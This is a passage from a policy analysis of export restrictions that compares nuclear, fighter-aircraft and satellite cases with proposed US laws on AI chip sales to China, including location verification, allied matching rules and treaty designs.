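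Venezuela's F-16s also show that an aircraft seller keeps some control after delivery, because fighters need spare parts and upgrades. The United States stopped supplying these in the 2000s as relations with President Hugo Chávez worsened. That weakened the planes, but the United States lost the customer when Venezuela ordered Russian Su-30 fighters in 2006. The H200 chips that the United States has allowed into China, by contrast, will keep running without such support.

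### Satellites as munitions

In 1996 the Clinton administration finished moving commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. That February a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed. Loral engineers helped review the failure, and many in Congress believed their advice could improve Chinese missiles.

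Congress responded in the defense law for 1999 by putting all such satellites back on the munitions list from March 15, 1999. The State Department could still license each export, but because Congress had written the blanket classification into law, officials couldn't remove even a harmless satellite from the list. An American company needed a munitions license to sell a television satellite to Canada. For China the change amounted to a ban, because the government stopped granting the approvals that exports there required.

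The controls also applied to American parts inside foreign satellites, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid them. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, marketed a satellite as "ITAR-free", referring to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. China bought several and used its own rockets to launch them, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. Some contained American parts that the supplier had wrongly described as uncontrolled, and Thales Alenia Space stopped marketing the line in 2013.

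Manufacturers blamed the 1999 law for a steep loss of business, but the size of the loss is in dispute. American companies generally had about three-quarters of the world market in the mid-1990s, according to industry estimates. By the mid-2000s, their share was near a quarter in some estimates and 40 or 50 percent in others. The estimated loss depends on the starting year, whether analysts count satellites or revenue, and whether they include satellites that governments buy from their own industries.

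The choice of starting year matters most in measuring the American loss of market share, because orders for several large satellite telephone networks swelled American sales in the 1990s and that market collapsed around 2000, about when the law took effect. European manufacturers were also improving for reasons unrelated to the controls. Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who regrets his vote for the controls, is right that they led a foreign company to design out American parts, but it sold too few of those satellites to account for most of the lost share. The controls probably did more harm through delays and paperwork on sales to friendly countries, which market-share figures can't separate from other causes.

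In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported that most commercial satellites could safely leave the munitions list. A law signed in January 2013 gave the President back the power to move them, and new rules moved them in November 2014. Congress kept the ban on exporting satellites to China, North Korea and countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The broad restriction lasted more than 15 years, while the narrow ban on China, which few American allies or customers had reason to fight, is still in force after 27 years.

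### The cases side by side

| Case | Type of term | Dates | Suppliers | Main exceptions | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE's promise not to enrich or reprocess | Blanket, for one country | Since 2009 | Seven reactor exporters in 2014 | None | Still in force |
| US policy on enrichment by other partners | Case by case | Since 2013 | The same seven | – | Still in force, but far looser since 2025 |
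| Nuclear suppliers' restraint on enrichment technology | Each seller's discretion | Mid-1970s to 2011 | A handful with the technology | No contractual transfers to new countries | Members replaced it with written criteria |
| Nuclear suppliers' written criteria | Conditions for every buyer | Since 2011 | A handful with the technology | Regional inspections for Argentina and Brazil | Still in force |
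| Combat aircraft for Latin America | Blanket in practice | 1977 to 1997 | At least four | Venezuela's F-16s | President restored case-by-case decisions |
| Satellites on the munitions list | Blanket classification, licenses case by case | 1999 to 2014 | US and European makers, and a few others | – | Congress and the President moved most of them off it |
| Satellites for China | Blanket prohibition | Since 1999 | The same makers | – | Still in force |

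In these cases, the type of term doesn't predict how long a restriction lasts. Vague restraint on enrichment technology lasted more than three decades, and a flat ban on satellite exports to China has lasted almost as long. The aircraft policy changed from a strict rule to case-by-case decisions in 1981, but the change led to only one notable sale. What sellers stood to lose by refusing seems to have mattered more. Refusing to sell enrichment plants protected the sellers' fuel business, and refusing to sell fighters lost them little business until Chile wanted some.

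The number of suppliers mattered mainly where sellers competed for the same order. French companies sold fighters and satellites that Washington had refused to sell, but no supplier offered Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. In this respect, advanced AI chips resemble enrichment technology for now, because Huawei can't make enough of them. But Huawei wants to sell its chips, whereas the owners of enrichment plants preferred to sell fuel.

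Exceptions usually didn't end a restriction. India and Venezuela each got one, and the rule continued to apply to everyone else, as it still does in India's case. But exceptions strengthened later requests. South Korea cited Japan as a precedent, and the UAE's agreement gives it a formal right to do the same with Saudi Arabia.

The table has only seven rows from three fields, chosen because they differ, so it isn't a test and can't show how common any outcome is. The cases also aren't independent, because the same government wrote or led almost all of the arrangements, and partners in one negotiation cited the results of another. Nuclear exports are also backed by a treaty with almost universal membership and by international inspectors, and AI chips have neither.

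The goods also age at different rates. A centrifuge built to a 1970s design can still make bomb material, so a supplier that refused to sell one fifty years ago still benefits. A reactor can keep its owner dependent on fuel and parts for 60 years. The H200 fell two generations behind NVIDIA's best chips within about two years of reaching the market. A ban on one model of chip therefore loses much of its value before most of the restrictions in the table would have had their first serious review, and a government that wants to stay ahead has to keep extending the ban to newer chips.

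## Designs meant to make restraint last

The US restriction on the H200 ended because the President wanted it to, and BIS could carry out his decision in six pages, without a vote. Members of both parties in Congress now want to make such reversals harder. They plan to attach three bills to the annual defense act, each combining a fixed requirement with some discretion for officials.

| Bill | Fixed part | Left to officials | Failure it addresses |
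|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban on exporting the most powerful chips to China | Licenses for weaker chips, after notice to Congress | An administration loosens the rules by itself |
| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips need a way to verify where they are | The method, which can vary by country and company | Diversion |
| Match Act | Allies must match US controls on chipmaking machines by a deadline | Negotiations, and the list of machines | Backfill |

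On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed, Eastland reported the next day. Negotiators had not published the final text by December 5. Both chambers still have to pass the defense act, and Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have little choice because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. In November the White House had not endorsed the bills, although it had added language on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

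The terms below come from earlier published versions, so some details may differ in the final act, though people familiar with the negotiations described the late changes as minimal.

### A limit written into law

Brian Mast offered the most detailed public version of the AI Overwatch Act in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It keeps the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP but would remove officials' discretion over chips above it. They would have to refuse every application to send one to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries.

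For chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, the limit drops to 4,800 TPP, or less for chips with high performance density. NVIDIA therefore couldn't design a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 and sell it in both countries, which the January rule arguably allows. But the ban doesn't count memory bandwidth, so a company could still release a chip like the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory, and apply for a license.

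BIS could not adjust these limits until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It would then need to give Congress 30 days' notice and win a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee.

Reports conflict on how long the ban would last. Mast's version has no end date, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised ban as permanent. But the Senate had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months in July, according to a news report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026), and Eastland's later account still gives "at least 18 months".

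An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028. Trump has suggested Blackwell sales to China might begin in two or three years, so the ban would lapse before the earliest date he has mentioned. It would prevent a sudden concession at the next summit but not the slower loosening he has already described.

Chips below the limit, such as the H200, would stay under case-by-case review, but Congress would see each proposed license 30 days before BIS could issue it, or 60 days if it was submitted between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. BIS would have to send Congress the quantity, buyer, conditions and several certifications with supporting analysis, including one that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military. Officials would struggle to certify this for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list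 of Chinese military companies.

Under Mast's version, Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30-day waiting period. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, has the same waiting period but no such provision. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since 1976.

Congress has had little success blocking sales through that review. The president can veto a resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override any of them. Even in the new Congress, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted. Mast's clause also doesn't guarantee a vote within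 the 30 days, so a party leader could block a resolution by not scheduling it.

Advance notice to Congress can still change a sale. In 1986 President Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from a Saudi arms package after Congress passed a resolution against it, and Congress fell one vote short of overriding his veto. For AI chips, 30 days' notice would give members time to ask about an empty office before the sale instead of six months after it.

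Both the April and June versions would also cancel existing licenses for China and block new ones until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy. Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so the department could decide how long this freeze on H200 sales lasts.

Todd Tiahrt, the former congressman who regrets the satellite law, opposes all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He warns that extra cost and uncertainty will lead customers to build on other countries' technology, and that they will be hard to win back. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huawei's protected home market the best remaining argument against the bills.

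That argument is weaker than it sounds for the AI Overwatch Act. BIS already refuses Blackwell sales to China, NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue there, and Beijing itself restricts the weaker chips. The law would therefore cost NVIDIA little this year, but the company would lose the chance that this president or a future one changes the rule in its favor.

Mast's version would also let American companies that meet security standards install advanced chips in most other countries without individual licenses, as long as they kept more than half of their computing power in the United States. Companies that benefited from this exemption would have a reason to defend the law.

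### Checking where a chip is

Jensen Huang conceded under oath on December 1 that some NVIDIA chips had reached China, according to The Business Times. The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal such cases as they happen. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version in June, in a second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI data-center chips come with a mechanism for verifying that nobody has diverted them.

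The mechanism could be an inspector who counts chips, a regular statement from a reliable American operator, or a location check over the network. In a network check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer.

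A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, which causes false alarms. A smuggler would need to copy the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. Disconnecting the chip would end the replies, but the silence would alert the seller, and the department could require companies to report it.

The location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so a Chinese company renting 700 H200s in Malaysia would pass. Chips exported before the requirement took effect would be covered only if they moved again. Huizenga's version rules out kill switches, so an inspector who found a diverted chip could not turn it off. Officials could still use the location data to decide which buyers to refuse in the future.

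The industry's objection that tracking is untested and may be infeasible is now much weaker. Audits and signed statements would count as tracking, the department couldn't require hardware changes for location checks, and NVIDIA is now introducing tracking itself.

A better objection is that buyers may not trust a chip that reports its position. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 could be tracked or disabled remotely. If buyers elsewhere share that suspicion, Chinese chips without the mechanism will look more attractive. Huizenga's version addresses this by letting the department waive the requirement if enough competing foreign chips reach the market, after sending Congress a detailed analysis. The waiver would give manufacturers a reason to exaggerate the competition.

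### Matching the allies' controls

The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, says allied companies are replacing American machines in China because their governments' controls are looser. Bonnet and colleagues' trade figures for chipmaking equipment support this claim.

American diplomats would first ask the allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt controls with "the same practical effect" as American ones. In April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) allowed 150 days for this, with one extension of up to 90. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allowed 240 days, with one extension of up to 60. If the President signs the act in mid-December, the first deadline would fall in May 2027 under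 the Senate's terms or in August 2027 under the House's.

After the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to machines from any ally that had not complied. The minimum share of American content that normally triggers those controls would fall to zero, so a Dutch machine with one American component could need an American license.

Both versions would also require the United States to monitor how allies apply their controls. If it found that an ally had "materially weakened" them, it would have to restore its own controls within 60 days. The House version counts the way officials handle licenses, so an ally that kept a strict rule but approved the sales anyway could be found to have weakened its controls. The H200 ban might have weakened in the same way if BIS had never amended its rule.

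The list of controlled machines would depend on what China can make. The House version directs officials to determine whether China already produces a type of machine in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese machine is "comparable" if advanced chipmakers outside China would be equally happy to buy it. Once China makes a good substitute, blocking sales of the foreign machine achieves little, and it can come off the list without a political fight. But officials would have to guess what a Taiwanese chipmaker would buy if it had a free choice, and the sellers of the controlled machines would supply much of the evidence.

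The deadline would give Chinese factories five to ten months to stockpile, as they did in 2023. Both versions require steps against stockpiling before officials can extend the deadline, but not during the original period.

ASML and other toolmakers have won one change. Earlier drafts would have stopped them from maintaining restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that the latest version lets them do so with American permission. That is a large concession, since machines gradually stop working without servicing. Maintenance will now depend on which licenses American officials choose to grant.

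Tiahrt's satellite comparison applies best to this bill, because a zero-percent threshold would give ASML and its suppliers the same incentive to design out American parts. A specialized light source is much harder to replace than a satellite component, so the threat should work for some years. Beijing also objects. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Liu Chang, a spokesman for China's Washington embassy, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

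### Treaties that offer chips in exchange for inspection

Unlike the Match Act, which would force other suppliers to follow American rules, a treaty would need their consent. In 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

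An agreement among suppliers to sell chips only to certified countries would replace Washington's preferences with a test that any government could pass, much as the nuclear suppliers' 2011 criteria did. A government that wanted chips would have to accept supervision of how companies used them. Chip sellers would gain a large market of certified countries, so they would lose less by refusing the rest. The agreement would fail if a major supplier stayed outside it. China is the obvious candidate because it makes its own chips and could sell them to uncertified buyers once it has enough.

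Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. It would include China from the start, with the United States and China leading a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and tracks AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another but not to countries outside the coalition. The draft sets stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips.

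Stricter limits on chipmaking machines than on chips make sense because a member may leave the agreement. Suppose a country imports 200,000 chips a year and each lasts five years. If it leaves and its imports stop, its million chips will dwindle to none over five years. If it had bought chipmaking machines instead, it could go on producing chips for decades, as long as it could maintain the machines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

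Members' shared controls could also allow sales among members unless someone objects, or forbid them unless someone approves. If sales are allowed by default, a country planning to leave could stockpile goods before anyone had a reason to stop it. Requiring approval makes that harder, but it removes much of the benefit of joining, and a deadlocked committee would in effect ban sales. A compromise would be to allow sales automatically up to a yearly limit and require approval above it.

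Neither proposal is close to adoption. Both assume that the governments that would have to sign already want to limit one another, but the United States and China still disagree about who may rent chips in Malaysia.

### Moving thresholds and expiry dates

A fixed performance limit goes out of date, so drafters could tie it to something that changes, though the effect would depend on what they chose. If the limit for China were 40 percent of the best American chip's TPP, it would be 21,600 based on the B300's 54,000, close to the present limit. When a chip twice as fast came out, the limit would rise to 43,200 and the B200 would qualify, without any official deciding to release it. The rule would preserve America's relative lead while China's computing power kept growing.

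John Moolenaar's proposal would tie the limit to China's own production instead. If the best chip that China makes in volume had a TPP of 10,000, and the limit were set 10 percent above that, the H200 would stay barred. This addresses backfill, since Chinese buyers would get little more from NVIDIA than they could buy at home. But someone would have to estimate Chinese production, which Huawei partly conceals. If NVIDIA persuaded officials that the right figure was 15,000, the limit would be 16,500 and the H200 would qualify. The January 2026 cap avoided this problem by using sales that NVIDIA could count, but it had the flaw that the total could only rise.

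Expiry dates differ in whether inaction ends the restriction or keeps it. The House version of the Match Act would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the suspended affiliates rule returns in January unless BIS acts again. The second arrangement is better for supporters of restraint, since a busy or divided government often does nothing.

Short terms also give a restriction more chances to lapse. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of success, a restriction that needs renewing every 18 months has a 59 percent chance of lasting nine years, compared with 90 percent for one on a five-year term. The annual defense act improves the odds, because supporters can attach a renewal to it every year. A short term may also be necessary to get a restriction adopted at all, as it was for the coffee exporters. Senators accepted an 18-month ban and might have rejected a permanent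 one.

A restriction can outlast its legal basis if the government still wants it. The law behind American dual-use export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress replaced the law in 2018. This depended on every president in those 17 years wanting to keep the controls.

### Published reasons

Publishing each license would let outsiders see when officials loosen case-by-case review. The United States already publishes the buyer, quantity and estimated cost of large government arms sales. It could publish the same facts for each chip license, with a short explanation of why officials thought the risk acceptable. Outsiders could then compare the reasons, and a company could complain if it was refused a license on grounds that hadn't stopped a competitor from getting one.

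Publishing approvals can also weaken restraint, because each one becomes an argument for the next applicant, as Japan's nuclear permissions did for South Korea. If BIS had published its reasons for approving all 150,000 of Tencent's chips, Alibaba would have quoted them. Publishing refusals and the reasons for them would help, because officials could then cite precedents too.

Reasons can also become a formality, like the statements of low diversion risk in the H200 applications. A published reason is most useful when it includes a fact that a journalist or a rival company can check, such as an address. Sellers will object that competitors could see their customers and prices, but publishing a few months late and leaving out prices would largely solve this. BIS had approved only 21 applications for these chips by May, so publishing the reasons would take little work.

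### Equal treatment, compensation and penalties

An equal-treatment clause gives each buyer the right to any better terms that another receives, which makes a government more cautious about the first concession. Suppose one favored buyer's order is worth 10 and causes 3 in harm, and nine other buyers would each place an order worth 2 that also causes 3 in harm. Without the clause, the government sells only to the favored buyer, for a net gain of 7. With it, the government would have to sell to all ten, and the orders would be worth 28 but cause 30 in harm, so it refuses.

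If the favored buyer's order is later worth 13, however, selling to all ten buyers gains 31, and the government gives in to everyone at once. An equal-treatment clause among buyers therefore makes exceptions rarer but much larger. The UAE's nuclear agreement has one, and it didn't stop Washington from offering Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment. An equal-treatment clause among suppliers is safer because it spreads restraint. The Match Act's requirement of "the same practical effect" protects American toolmakers from losing orders to competitors in allied countries with looser rules.

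Compensation addresses the pressure from companies that lose sales. Among the cartel features that Levenstein and Suslow studied, it had the strongest link to cartel survival. Governments have occasionally tried it, as in 1998, when Ukraine gave up a contract to supply turbines for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant and the United States offered it nuclear cooperation and economic help in return. Russia then built the turbines itself, so the United States had compensated one supplier but another took its place.

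A government that compensates companies for lost sales also has to decide how much those sales were worth. Huang's estimate of the Chinese market is about five times the rate of NVIDIA's latest licensed sales there. Neither number measures what NVIDIA would sell without restrictions, and a company being compensated would choose the higher one. NVIDIA needs no payment while demand for its chips exceeds supply. ASML depends more on China and has a much better claim. The Senate's version of the Match Act would have diplomats consider "positive incentives" for the Dutch government. Easier licenses for other markets, as in Mast's exemption for trusted companies, cost taxpayers less than cash payments.

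To deter backfill, the expected penalty must exceed what the other supplier would gain. If an ally's company would earn 30 from a sale and has a 60 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 50. Losing access to American parts would cost a toolmaker far more than the required penalty, so the Match Act's threat is large enough if allies believe it. They may doubt that Washington would disable a company that its own chip industry depends on. The threat also can't deter suppliers that are already cut off from American technology, such as Huawei.
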